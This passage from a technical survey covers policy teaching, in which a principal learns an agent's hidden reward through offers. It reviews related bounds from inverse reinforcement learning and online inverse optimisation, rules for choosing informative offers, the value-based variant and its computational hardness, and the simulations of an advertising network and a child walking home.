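Sampling also weakens the bound on rounds, because each failure is then guaranteed to remove only a fraction k of the volume, where k is smaller than 1/e, and b becomes 1/(1 − k). If k were 1/5, the bound for the 16-state problem would rise from 264 to about 540.

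### When the learner designs the tasks

Later work on related problems shows that the factor |S| can disappear if the learner has more freedom. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a machine that acts for a human in a series of tasks. The human's hidden reward function stays the same, and each task adds a known reward to it, just as an offer adds Δ to R. The machine learns about the hidden part from the human's demonstrations. The aim is to predict the human's behaviour in new tasks, whereas a principal wants to change the agent's behaviour.

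If the machine can design the tasks, it can find the hidden reward in every state to within an accuracy α after O(log(1/α)) demonstrations, however many states there are. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which the human can either stay in each state forever or move to a reference state where the reward is zero. The human stays if the hidden reward plus the task's reward is positive, and leaves if it is negative. One demonstration shows the human's choice in every state, so the machine can run a binary search in all of them in parallel.

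Eleven demonstrations are enough to find each hidden reward to within 0.0021, half the side of the cube in the 16-state example, if the rewards lie between −4 and 4. The centroid bound for that example is 264 rounds. A principal could not use the demonstration method, because it cannot redesign the agent's environment, make negative payments or exceed its budget.

Amin and colleagues also consider a fixed environment where the machine can choose only the added rewards. This is closer to policy teaching, although the machine can still make the added rewards negative or as large as it likes. They prove that a suitable sequence of O(d² log(d/α)) tasks exists, where d is the number of unknown rewards. The accuracy of this sequence depends on how much the available policies differ in the states they visit. If all the policies visit any given state equally often, the machine learns nothing, whatever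 rewards it adds.

In another version, an adversary chooses the tasks, and the machine makes a mistake whenever its policy is worse for the human than the best policy by more than α. The machine keeps an ellipsoid around the remaining candidates and uses its centre as its guess. An ellipsoid is much easier to compute with than an arbitrary convex set, but each mistake is guaranteed to shrink its volume by only about 3% when d = 15. The machine makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/α) mistakes, or about 3,500 for d = 15 and α = 0.01.

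The proof protects a small box around the true reward from being cut away, much as the repaired centroid argument does. The machine cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, although the demonstration would justify a deeper cut.

Amin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. An adversary can force any method to make Ω(|S| log(1/α)) mistakes, even with only two actions. The adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the added reward so that the machine has a roughly even chance of being wrong. Each answer only halves the range of possible rewards in that state.

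This lower bound resembles the centroid bound, but it does not show that policy teaching needs that many rounds, because the principal chooses its own offers and each response covers every state. Zhang and Parkes prove no lower bound for their problem, so the factor |S| may come from their method of proof.

### When the bound counts lost utility

Another group of papers studies online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, a learner recommends an option from a menu and then sees which one the agent chooses. Each option is described by d numbers, and the agent picks the option with the highest weighted sum of those numbers, using weights hidden from the learner. A policy can be treated as an option, with the expected discounted visits to each state as its numbers and the agent's rewards as the weights.

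These papers measure regret rather than the number of mistakes. Regret here means the total utility the agent would lose by following the recommendations. An adversary may choose the menus.

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a map service that sees which routes drivers take. The service guesses how a driver weighs time, distance and traffic, and recommends the best route under that guess. If the driver takes another route, the difference between the two routes defines a half-space that contains the driver's true weights. The guess lies outside that half-space or on its boundary.

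They run into the same difficulty with thin sets. If the service always guesses the centroid of the remaining candidates, their bound on regret is exp(O(d log d)). If it first enlarges the set by a distance of 1/T in every direction, where T is the number of rounds, the bound falls to O(d log T). The enlarged set always contains a small ball around the true weights, so its volume cannot fall below the ball's.

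In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) gave an earlier method with a bound of O(d⁴ log T). Both this method and the later one with the O(d log T) bound become slow over many rounds because they store a constraint from every round. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) matched the O(d log T) bound without storing these constraints. Their learner keeps only its current guess and a d × d matrix that determines how far to move the guess in each direction, so the work per round does not grow with T.

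In 2026, four papers removed the dependence on T while keeping the bound polynomial in d:

- In August, Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, proved a bound of O(d), but with a method whose work per round grows like T^Θ(d).
- In September, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, obtained the same order with only O(d²) time per round.
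- Later that month, Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reduced the bound to O(√d) with a randomised method, but had no polynomial bound on its running time.
- In October, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, proved a bound of 12.75√d for a method that runs in polynomial time and uses no randomness. An AI system called Colosseum found the proof, and the researchers checked it with the proof checker Lean.

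No method can guarantee regret of lower order than √d when the weights and the options have length at most 1. An adversary can force this much regret by giving each of the d weights a size of 1/√d and a random sign. In each of the first d rounds, it offers two opposite options that differ only in one attribute it has not used before. The learner can only guess the sign, so it loses 1/√d per round on average, or √d in total. Sakaue and colleagues stated a lower bound of Ω(d) in 2025 for longer options, which becomes Ω(√d) after rescaling. With 16 unknown weights, the best possible worst-case regret is between 4 and 51.

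These results do not bound the number of rounds in policy teaching. A learner can make infinitely many mistakes with finite total regret if the losses shrink quickly enough, and Sakaue points out that his theorem does not limit the number of suboptimal recommendations. A principal's offer fails even if the agent only slightly prefers its own policy to the target. The number of rounds in which the agent prefers its own policy by at least some amount m is at most the total regret divided by m. But even this bound would be difficult to apply, because the learner can guess any set of weights, whereas a principal needs a guess for which an admissible offer exists.

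Bounds on the number of mistakes need stronger assumptions. In *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, Kitaoka (2026) assumes a uniform margin, meaning that the agent's best option is never almost tied with another. One version of his method then has a mistake bound proportional to the inverse square of the margin. He also cites Oki and Sakaue's bound of O(d log d) for M-convex menus, whose options have an exchange structure. The strictness margin ε does not guarantee a uniform margin, because ε applies to the principal's guess, and the agent's actual preference between its own policy and the target may be arbitrarily weak.

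| Source | Who chooses the tasks or offers | What the bound counts | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Parkes, with the later repair | The principal, within a budget | Rounds | States × log_b(2Rmax/δ), plus 1 | None proved |
| Amin and colleagues | The learner, freely | Demonstrations | O(log(1/α)) | None given |
| Amin and colleagues | An adversary | Mistakes that cost more than α | O(d² log(d/α)) | Ω(d log(1/α)) |
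| Gollapudi and colleagues | An adversary | Lost utility | O(d log T) or exp(O(d log d)) | None given |
| Gupta and colleagues | An adversary | Lost utility | O(√d) | Ω(√d) |

All the upper bounds in the table assume that the agent chooses optimally, or at least no worse than the learner recommends. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that a half-space inferred from a suboptimal choice can exclude the true weights, just as a single mistake by the agent in the elicitation loop can eliminate the true reward.

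The method by Gupta and colleagues tolerates errors better because it adjusts a single guess and never permanently rules anything out. If the agent's errors add up to C, the method's regret is O(√d + C), so a few small errors increase it only slightly. A comparable guarantee for policy teaching would need a loop that treats each response as evidence about the reward, not as proof.

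## How to choose an informative offer

The loop works with any guess and any offer that satisfy the constraints, so the principal can choose a pair from which it will learn a lot if the agent refuses. The principal could guess the centroid, but the centroid is slow to compute and doesn't determine which offer to make. Zhang and Parkes proposed a faster rule that picks the guess and the offer together.

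### Slack on two sides

The rule is based on slack, which is how much a reward function can change before the optimal policy does. A guess R̂ and an offer Δ̂ have two kinds:

- Agent-side slack is how far R̂ lies inside the IRL constraints from the agent's behaviour so far. If it is small, R̂ is at the edge of the consistent set, and many of the reward functions near it are already excluded.
- Target-side slack is how far R̂ + Δ̂ lies inside the constraints that make the target policy optimal. If it is large, the offer would work even if the guess were some way off, so a refusal rules out many other reward functions too.

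If both slacks are at least β, every reward function in a cube with sides of β(1 − γ) around the guess satisfies the same constraints. A refusal then rules out the whole cube, just as it rules out the smaller cube that the strictness margin ε guarantees. If β is much larger than ε and the cube stays within the limit Rmax, almost all of the cube was still in the consistent set before the refusal.

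The two-fork example shows why target-side slack matters. Suppose the principal first guesses that both gaps are 2.5. Offering just over 2.5 at each fork would be enough if the guess were right, but it works for only an eighth of the triangle of candidates. Offering (5, 5) is also admissible and works for half of the triangle.

### The slack linear program

The principal solves for a reward function R, an offer Δ, a slack β and a number α(s) for each state:

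maximise β − λ Σ α(s), subject to

- (Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ β, for the agent's first policy π;
- (Pπ′ − Pa)(I − γPπ′)⁻¹(R + Δ̂) ≥ β, for each later response π′ to an earlier offer Δ̂;
- (PπT − Pa)(I − γPπT)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ β, for the target policy π_T;
- α(s) ≥ R(s), α(s) ≥ −R(s) and β ≥ 0.

The loop's existing constraints also apply, including the budget and the margin ε. The first three lines hold for every state and alternative action.

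Since β can't exceed any of the slacks, maximising it raises the smallest one. Using the same β for the agent and the target keeps the principal from choosing a guess that is deep inside the consistent set but for which the incentives it can offer would barely induce the target policy.

The last line makes α(s) at least |R(s)|, so λ Σ α(s) penalizes large rewards. Without an offer, doubling every reward doubles the agent-side slack, so Zhang and Parkes add the penalty to keep the program from picking large rewards just to increase β.

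With λ = 0, the program for the two forks is easy to solve by hand. Both gaps must be at least β, and each payment must exceed its gap by β, so the payments add up to at least 4β. The budget limits β to 2.5, which gives a guess of (2.5, 2.5) and an offer of (5, 5). If the agent refuses only at fork A, its gap there must be at least 5 + β, so the payments add up to at least 5 + 4β. The next guess is (6.25, 1.25), and the next offer is (7.5, 2.5). The centroid rule with equal sharing gives the same offers from different guesses. In less symmetrical problems, the two rules may give different offers.

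Zhang and Parkes give no rule for choosing λ, though the choice matters. A gap of β at a fork requires rewards whose absolute values add up to at least β, so the objective for two forks is β − 2λβ. Any λ below 1/2 leaves the solution unchanged. Above 1/2, the best β is zero, so the principal guesses that the agent is indifferent and may offer almost nothing. With n similar forks the threshold is 1/n, so a λ that is harmless in a small problem can drive β to zero in a large one.

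The program also needs a small correction, because the slack constraints in the workshop paper cover every action, including the one the policy already takes. Comparing an action with itself makes the left-hand side zero, which would force β to be zero. The principal has to leave out these comparisons and comparisons between actions with identical effects.

In round t the program has about 2t|S||A| constraints. For 100 states and 5 actions, that is about 10,000 in the tenth round, which standard software handles easily. An earlier version in the conference paper maximised the agent-side slack first and the target-side slack second. Of the four rules compared in the simulated walk home, it needed the fewest rounds.

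The slack rule has no logarithmic bound on the number of rounds. The point with the most slack is as far as possible from the nearest boundary, but it may be far from the centroid. For example, in a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 100, the largest circle that fits is right next to the base. A response that ruled out everything from the base to the far side of that circle would remove only about 4% of the area, whereas any straight cut through the centroid removes at least 44%. The loop still ends after finitely many rounds, as it does with any choice of guess.

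### The advertising simulation

The main evidence for the single linear program comes from a simulated advertising network. An advertiser who doesn't know what a publisher values pays it to arrange the links on the publisher's website in a particular way. A website's link structure can be modelled as a Markov decision process, since the links on each page affect where visitors go next.

The average of about 10 rounds for up to 100 states comes from this simulation. Zhang and Parkes left out the full results for lack of space and report the average only in a footnote to the workshop paper. The footnote doesn't compare the rule with others or give the spread around the average, so it shows that the rule can work quickly but not how much of the speed is due to slack. Zhang and colleagues used the ad-network setting again in 2009 to demonstrate their heuristics.

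### Information gain and volume removal

Robotics researchers face a similar choice when they learn a person's preferences by asking which of several robot movements the person likes best. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) selects the question with the greatest expected information gain. For an offer Δ and a response π′, the same quantity is

H(π′ given Δ) − E_R[H(π′ given R and Δ)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E_R is the average over the principal's beliefs about R. The first term is the principal's uncertainty about the response. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the principal knew R, because the agent's choice is partly random. An informative question is therefore hard for the questioner to predict but easy for the person to answer.

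Volume removal instead favours the question expected to eliminate the largest share of candidates. If all candidates are equally likely and a share p_i of them would lead to response i, the expected share removed is 1 − Σ p_i². When people answer the questions, this rule can favour ones that are hard to answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants answered 15 questions chosen by each method. The robot learned faster with information gain. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with that method, especially early on.

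Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, use volume in the reverse situation, where a teacher knows the reward and picks demonstrations for a learner. They draw N random reward weights w_j and score a set of demonstrations D by

G(D) = −(1/N) × (the number of w_j consistent with D).

Adding whichever demonstration improves G the most at each step is a good approximation to choosing the best set. The stated guarantee is that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible G, but G is negative, so the guarantee makes sense only for the volume removed, 1 + G. It also doesn't carry over directly to a principal, because the principal can't know the agent's response in advance.

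In four navigation tasks, the best demonstrations started where two routes were almost equally good. Learners given random demonstrations needed about 16 times as many as learners given the best ones in two tasks, and 8 times as many in the other two. Near-ties are informative because a small difference in the reward would change the choice. But a principal who wants the agent to follow the target policy has reason to avoid them, because the agent could choose either option.

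An agent that always chooses optimally has no randomness apart from ties, so the second term of the information gain is zero. This makes it possible to compare two first offers in the two-fork example, assuming that every point in the triangle is equally likely:

| | Offer (5, 5) | Offer (2.75, 2.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent complies at both forks | 50% | 15% |
| Expected information gain | 1.5 bits | 1.93 bits |
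| Expected share of candidates removed | 62.5% | 73% |
| Expected rounds until an offer works | 2 | 2.35 |

The last row holds if every later offer is the one most likely to work. The lower offer is better by both measures of learning because it splits the candidates more evenly among the four possible responses. But it usually fails, and the principal needs only an offer that works, so the most informative offer can be the wrong one to make.

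The conflict between an offer's chance of success and its informativeness weakens in larger problems. With ten forks, splitting the budget equally works for only about one candidate in 2,800, so the principal should expect its first offer to fail whatever it chooses. An equal split is also quite informative, because the agent complies at any given fork with a probability of about 65%. In early rounds, what a refusal rules out matters most, but the chance of success becomes more important as fewer candidates remain.

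Information gain is also harder to compute than slack. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould et al., 2025) estimates it by drawing reward functions from the current beliefs, simulating behaviour under each one, and repeating this for every candidate query. Running more of the simulations on promising queries matches the basic method's performance with about half as many simulations. A principal would have to search over all admissible offers this way, whereas the slack program finds an offer directly.

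### Minimax regret

Some methods prepare for the worst case instead of averaging over beliefs. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) looks for a policy that can't turn out much worse than the best one, whichever remaining reward function is correct:

min over π of max over R and π′ of [V^π′(start) − V^π(start)],

where both values use the reward function R. The difference in brackets is the regret of choosing π. One way to choose questions is to halve the widest remaining range for any reward. Another is to ask about the rewards that matter most to the current minimax-regret solution, which reduces regret faster. The chosen policies also had much lower actual regret than maximin policies, which maximise the lowest possible value.

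Zhang and Parkes mention that it is desirable for a rule for choosing offers to minimise the maximum regret. But this criterion is little help when the principal cares only whether the agent follows the target policy. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, every offer has a maximum regret of 1 until one offer works for all the remaining candidates. The criterion is more useful when the principal values some policies more than others and would accept a second-best one.

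### Choosing states and environments

In active inverse reinforcement learning, a learner chooses the situations in which an expert demonstrates a task. The goal is usually for the learner to perform the task, not to change the expert's behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares two new rules for choosing these situations with earlier rules by Lopes and colleagues (2009), Brown and colleagues (2018) and Kweon and colleagues (2023). In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner chooses a whole environment instead of a starting state.

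In the table, s is a state, τ is the expert's demonstration, T is an environment, and I(x; y) is the information that x is expected to give about y. All quantities depend on the demonstrations so far.

| Rule | Proposed by | Quantity to maximise | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Lopes and colleagues | H(the expert's action probabilities in s) | Where is the expert's policy least certain? |
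| Value at risk | Brown and colleagues | A high percentile of V*(s) − V^π(s) | Where might the learner's policy π lose a lot? |
| Action entropy | Kweon and colleagues | Expected sum of H(action) along τ | Where are the expert's actions hardest to predict? |
| Reward-EIG | Bajgar and colleagues | I(τ; R) | Which demonstration reveals most about the reward? |
| PAC-EIG | Bajgar and colleagues | I(τ; E) | Which demonstration reveals most about the learner's mistakes? |
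| Maximin Bayesian regret | Kleine Buening and colleagues | min over π of E_R[V*(T) − V^π(T)] | Where would even the best policy under current beliefs do badly? |

In PAC-EIG, E labels each alternative action as no better than the learner's choice, better by too little to matter, or better by enough to matter. The name includes PAC, "probably approximately correct", because the learner wants a policy that is very likely to be close to optimal.

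Policy entropy can lead the learner to query a state where it already knows what to do. In an example by Bajgar and colleagues, one action in a state is worth either 5 or 7, and the other is worth 1. The learner should choose the first action, but the policy entropy is 1 bit because that action's exact value is uncertain. In another state, either action might be better, yet the entropy is only 0.86 bits. If choices affect only the immediate reward, the expert in the first state would choose the first action more than 99.9% of the time whether it was worth 5 or 7, so watching the expert there would also reveal almost nothing about the reward.

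Action entropy can fail completely as a selection criterion. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" that the expert can't leave. Every action there has the same result, so the expert chooses at random and the entropy stays high. The learner kept asking for demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. Information gain avoids this because its second term subtracts the expert's randomness.

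Learning the reward and learning to behave well can also require different queries. On a ten-by-ten grid with only two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gave more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret by the fiftieth query, ahead of both Reward-EIG and value at risk. Unweighted PAC-EIG did no better than those two, so the advantage came from the weighting. On a smaller grid where the expert could start anywhere, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG performed about equally well on both objectives.

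Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches its goal after a bounded expected number of queries, even with a noisy expert, but the bound is very loose. For 16 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.7, a rationality coefficient of 2 and tolerances of 0.1, the bound is about 10¹¹ queries. The centroid bound for policy teaching is far smaller, but it assumes an agent that never makes mistakes.

The method by Kleine Buening and colleagues is closer to policy teaching because the learner changes the environment between demonstrations. In one test, the expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals. In a fixed maze, the learner would find only one of them, but it found all three by moving the obstacles. The learner picks environments where its current beliefs would lead to the worst results, since it wants a reward estimate that works everywhere. A principal needs one offer that works for one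 agent, so it has no reason to look for cases where its guess is likely to fail.

Most of these rules need a probability distribution over rewards, which until recently was practical only for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by learning a distribution over action values, from which rewards can be computed with little computation. On small grids, choosing queries with this approximation worked nearly as well as with a much slower sampling method. An earlier fast method stopped improving after 10 queries and was overconfident, as its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, both Reward-EIG and value at risk clearly outperformed random queries.

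A rule for policy teaching could measure information relative to what the principal wants to do with it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information gain of new feedback f for a given use g as

I(F, g) − I(F and f, g),

where F is the existing feedback and I measures how uninformative the feedback is for that use. The learner picks the feedback with the largest gain in the worst case. For a principal, a natural choice of I would be the smallest share of the consistent set for which any single admissible offer fails. In the two-fork example, this share is half at the start. It falls to zero once one offer works for every remaining candidate, even if the principal still doesn't know either gap exactly.

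## Seeking the best reachable policy instead of a fixed one

A principal often has no single policy in mind. A teacher may approve of many study habits without knowing the best one a student would adopt for a limited supply of gold stars. Parents may want their child to come straight home, but would rather the child stop at the park on the way than never leave it. Zhang and Parkes call this version of the problem value-based policy teaching. The principal wants the best policy its budget can induce, but still does not know the agent's reward.

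The principal now has its own reward function G, where G(s) is its benefit when the agent is in state s. The value of a policy π to the principal is V_G^π(start), defined like the agent's value but with G in place of R. The principal looks for an offer Δ and a policy π that maximize V_G^π(start), subject to π being optimal for R + Δ and Δ being admissible for π. Payments count against the budget but do not reduce the principal's value, whereas *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) subtracts each payment from the principal's reward.

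### The loop with a moving record

The algorithm stores the best value found so far as V_max and searches only for improvements of at least κ, a small number.

1. Observe the agent's policy without an offer. Write down its IRL constraints, and set V_max to its value to the principal.
2. Find a reward function R̂ that fits every response so far, and an admissible offer Δ̂ that would strictly induce a policy worth at least V_max + κ if R̂ were right. If there are none, stop and keep the best offer so far.
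3. Offer Δ̂ and observe the agent's new policy π′.
4. If π′ is worth more than V_max, raise V_max to that value and save Δ̂ as the best offer.
5. Add the IRL constraints that π′ places on R + Δ̂, and go back to step 2.

In the fixed-target loop, the principal can stop as soon as the agent behaves as predicted. Here a correct prediction shows only that the offer works, and the agent's actual reward may allow a better policy. The response is also consistent with R̂, so the IRL constraints don't rule it out. The higher record keeps the principal from repeating the offer, because R̂ now remains a candidate only if another offer would beat that record under R̂.

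The two-fork example shows both possibilities. Suppose the target state has an expected discounted value to the principal of 3 at fork A and 2 at fork B, so the agent's policy is worth 0, 2, 3 or 5. The agent's gaps can be anywhere from 0 to 40, and the payments it collects can still total at most 10.

The principal first guesses gaps of (4, 8). Inducing the target at both forks would take more than 12, so it settles for fork A and offers (7, 0). The agent, whose actual gaps are (6, 2), complies at A as predicted, and the record rises to 3. Only compliance at both forks would improve on that, so the principal looks for gaps that add up to less than 10, with gA at most 7, and offers (7, 3). The agent complies at both forks, and the loop stops because no policy is worth more than 5.

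An agent with gaps (6, 9) gives the same first response, but refuses at B when offered (7, 3). If the principal then offers (3.5, 6.5), the agent refuses at both forks, so the gaps must add up to at least 10. The first offer was already the best one, but the principal needed two more rounds to find that out and got nothing in the second. It can, however, stop searching at any time and return to the best offer so far.

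### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and Parkes prove that the loop ends after finitely many rounds with a policy whose value is at least that of the best strictly inducible policy minus κ. A policy is strictly inducible if some admissible offer induces it with the margin ε. Each wrong prediction rules out a small cube of reward functions, and each correct one raises the record by at least κ. If values lie between 0 and 5 and κ is 0.01, the record can rise at most 500 times.

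Restricting the principal to strict offers can lower its payoff. An agent with gaps (6, 4) would be indifferent at both forks if offered (6, 4), and the principal would get anything from 0 to 5 depending on how the agent broke the ties. That offer uses the whole budget, so the principal can't add anything to break the ties, and the best strictly inducible policy is compliance at A, worth 3. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for a principal that knows the agent's reward approximately. A small error about the reward can sharply reduce the principal's payoff, because the agent's best policy changes abruptly. They prove that a robust offer with the best possible payoff exists if the principal could reach that payoff without using its whole budget when ties go its way. The agent with gaps (6, 4) doesn't meet this condition,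 because a payoff of 5 requires the whole budget.

The published algorithm can also save an offer that exceeds the budget. Step 2 ensures that Δ̂ is within budget under the policy the principal predicts, but step 4 saves the offer whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose the principal guesses gaps of (4, 25) and offers (7, 20), expecting to pay only at A. An agent with gaps (6, 2) complies at both forks. The principal records a value of 5 and stops, with an offer that costs about 10.9 per episode against a budget of 4.05. The principal can prevent this by calculating the offer's cost under the observed policy and saving the offer only if that cost is within budget. The proof still works, since the agent's unexpected response rules out R̂ anyway.

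### Why each step is harder

With one target policy, the principal knows how often the agent would visit each state, so its spending is a linear function of the payments. Now the visits depend on which policy the offer induces, and that policy is itself one of the unknowns. Zhang and Parkes add a variable X(s, a) for every state and action, which is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. They then link the principal's value to the agent's choice with two inequalities:

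Q_G(s, a) − M(1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)).

Here Q_G is the principal's action value and M is a large constant. If X(s, a) is 1, the M terms vanish and V_G(s) must equal Q_G(s, a). If X(s, a) is 0, the M terms are large enough that both inequalities hold automatically. Similar constraints cover the agent's value and the payments. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It stays linear when R is unknown, because R is only added to other terms.

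The problem is NP-hard even for a known or guessed reward, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. In the proof, each decision the principal could pay for corresponds to an item in a knapsack problem, with the necessary payment as its weight, the benefit to the principal as its value, and the budget as the knapsack's capacity. For example, if three decisions need payments of 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 7, 5 and 5, a principal with a budget of 10 should pay for the last two, even though the first offers the most value for money. The budgeted problem is still hard if the payments are subtracted from the principal's value. Zhang and Parkes left open how hard it is to maximise value net of payments with no budget limit.

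Approximation is easier in some environments. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* covers a principal that knows the agent's reward and whose bonuses can sum to at most a budget B. If the states form a tree, with only one way to reach each state, the principal can efficiently match the best value for budget B by spending at most B(1 + α), for any small α. If each action has only one possible outcome and the task ends after H steps, it can come within Hε of the best value while exceeding the budget by at most Hε, where ε is the step size for rounding rewards. These methods could help once the principal has chosen a guess, but step 2 also has to search over guesses.

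Not knowing the agent's reward function can by itself make the problem harder. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) consider a principal with no budget limit that wants to lead an agent to certain states at the lowest worst-case cost. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, and its reward function is one of a finite list that the principal has. If the principal knows which one, it can solve the problem in polynomial time. If it doesn't, and can adapt its offers as it watches the agent, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem becomes easy again if an agent with one of the listed reward functions would always demand more than an agent with any other, because the principal can then plan for that reward function alone.

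### Why the logarithmic bound fails

For any one policy, the reward functions for which an admissible offer would strictly induce it still form a convex set. But the principal now accepts any policy that beats the record, so the consistent set is the union of these sets over all such policies, and that union need not be convex.

Before the first offer in the two-fork example, the principal can improve on the record of 0 if either gap is below 10. Gaps of (2, 18) qualify because it can pay for the target at A, and gaps of (18, 2) qualify because it can pay for the target at B. At the midpoint, (10, 10), it can afford neither. The candidates form an L-shape whose centroid, if all points count equally, is at about (13.6, 13.6), outside the L. If the principal guesses the centroid, it has no admissible offer with which to test the guess.

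The logarithmic bound no longer applies, because it relies on a centroid argument that needs a convex set. The IRL constraints alone still describe a convex set, but its centroid may be a reward function for which no offer beats the record. The remaining bound is the exponential number of small cubes plus the number of times the record can rise. Zhang and Parkes count the tractable linear program and the logarithmic bound as advantages of the fixed-target version.

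A principal with a short list of acceptable policies could keep both advantages by running the fixed-target loop for each policy in turn, from best to worst. But even a few acceptable behaviors may make a long list, because a policy specifies an action in every state, including those the agent never reaches. "Walk straight home", for example, covers many policies.

### Searching over goal values

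In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues replace the gradually rising record with a binary search. The principal starts with lower and upper limits on the value it might achieve, and runs the elicitation loop with the midpoint as its goal. If a response reaches the goal, the principal raises the lower limit to the value just achieved plus κ. If no candidates remain, it lowers the upper limit to the midpoint. With values between 0 and 5 and κ = 0.01, the principal runs the loop at most nine times.

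If there are finitely many possible reward functions, the total number of rounds is at most nine plus the number of functions, and the set need not be convex. For a continuous range of rewards, Zhang and colleagues recover a logarithmic bound if the set of candidates is convex in every round and the principal can compute the flat boundary that separates the candidates from a failed guess. Their repaired centroid argument then applies to each run, and it still requires a cube around the actual reward and a margin of 2ε.

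The bound on the total number of rounds is the number of runs times the bound for one run. If the conditions held in the 16-state problem, where the bound for one run is 264 rounds, nine runs would take at most about 2,400 rounds. This bound is probably far too high, because the principal keeps what it has learned from one run to the next, while the proof assumes each run starts from scratch.

The binary search does not always make the set of candidates convex. It does in the two-fork example, because the first goal is about 2.5 and compliance at B alone does not reach it, so the candidates are those with gA below 10. But suppose the target state is worth 3 at either fork. The first goal is then just above 3, so the principal needs compliance at both forks and offers (5, 5). If the agent refuses at both, the next goal is about 1.5, and compliance at either fork would be enough. The candidates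 now include (6, 18) and (18, 6), but not their midpoint, (12, 12).

Zhang and colleagues apply the logarithmic bound only to agents that solve linear programs and principals with a single target decision, where the set is convex. The binary search is still useful there because the goal value can depend on the cost of the offer, so the principal can keep looking for a cheaper way to get the same behaviour.

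### The simulated walk home

The evidence that the value-based loop is fast in practice comes from Zhang and Parkes's simulation of a child walking home from school. On each square, the child can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. The park is two steps from the school, on one of the shortest routes home.

Zhang and Parkes generated random families in three ways. In "smooth" instances, every road square had the same reward for the child. In "bumpy" ones, the road rewards varied, and in a third group, all the rewards were random. In the first two groups, the child's reward was between 0.5 and 1.5 for the park and between 1 and 2 for home. The parents' reward was between −1.5 and −0.5 for the park and between 2 and 4 for home. The discount factor was 0.7, and ε and κ were both 0.01. One step in the park two steps after school changes the parents' value by at least 0.49 × 0.5, or about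 0.25, so κ was small enough for a difference of this size to count.

They set the budget so that the parents could usually get the child home after a stop at the park, but could rarely get the child to skip the park. This made the test fairly demanding, because in most runs the parents could not finish by reaching their ideal policy and had to rule out every reward function under which the budget would have allowed a better policy.

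The simulation compared four rules for choosing a guess and an offer. The principal picked the guess either for its agent-side slack or for the highest value the principal could get under it. Then the principal either maximised the offer's target-side slack or skipped that step. Zhang and Parkes averaged results over ten instances and cut off any run that reached 50 rounds.

The rule that maximised slack on both sides averaged fewer than 7 rounds at every problem size, up to 16 states. Choosing the highest promised value and then maximising target-side slack also worked well. Choosing the highest promised value alone did badly on the smaller problems, where it neither induced a good policy nor ruled out many candidates early. On the larger problems, all four rules averaged fewer than 15 rounds.

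The cut-off makes slow runs look faster than they were, but it can't explain the best result. Ten runs averaging fewer than 7 rounds take fewer than 70 in total, so at most one can have reached 50. Ten instances are still too few to show how often slow runs occur.

Computation time was a tighter limit than the number of rounds. On a Pentium IV with 2 GB of memory, CPLEX 10.1 took about 20 seconds to solve one mixed-integer program with 16 states, and 4 to 7 minutes with 20 states. The two-sided rule needs three such programs per round: one to choose the guess, one to find the best value reachable from it, and one to maximise the target-side slack.

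According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. But solving times in the simulation roughly doubled with each added state. At that rate, a thousandfold speed-up adds about 10 states and a millionfold one about 20, so a current solver would reach perhaps 30 to 40 states in the time that 20 took in 2008. Zhang and Parkes suggested that tighter limits on the agent's possible rewards would also help, because they allow a smaller M. In their experiments, they had set Rmax to twice the largest possible reward.

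The low round counts also depend on the simulated child always planning perfectly and the parents being able to see its full policy. If a real child misjudged one offer, the parents might wrongly conclude that nothing better was possible and stop too early.

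## What cannot be learned about the reward, and when it matters

When the loop stops, many reward functions usually still fit everything the agent has done. More offers would rule out some of them, but not all, however many the principal made. The differences between those that can't be ruled out don't matter as long as the principal changes only the payments, because they all lead to the same response to every offer. The differences can matter if the agent's surroundings change. The principal can also draw false conclusions if it has the wrong model of how the agent chooses.

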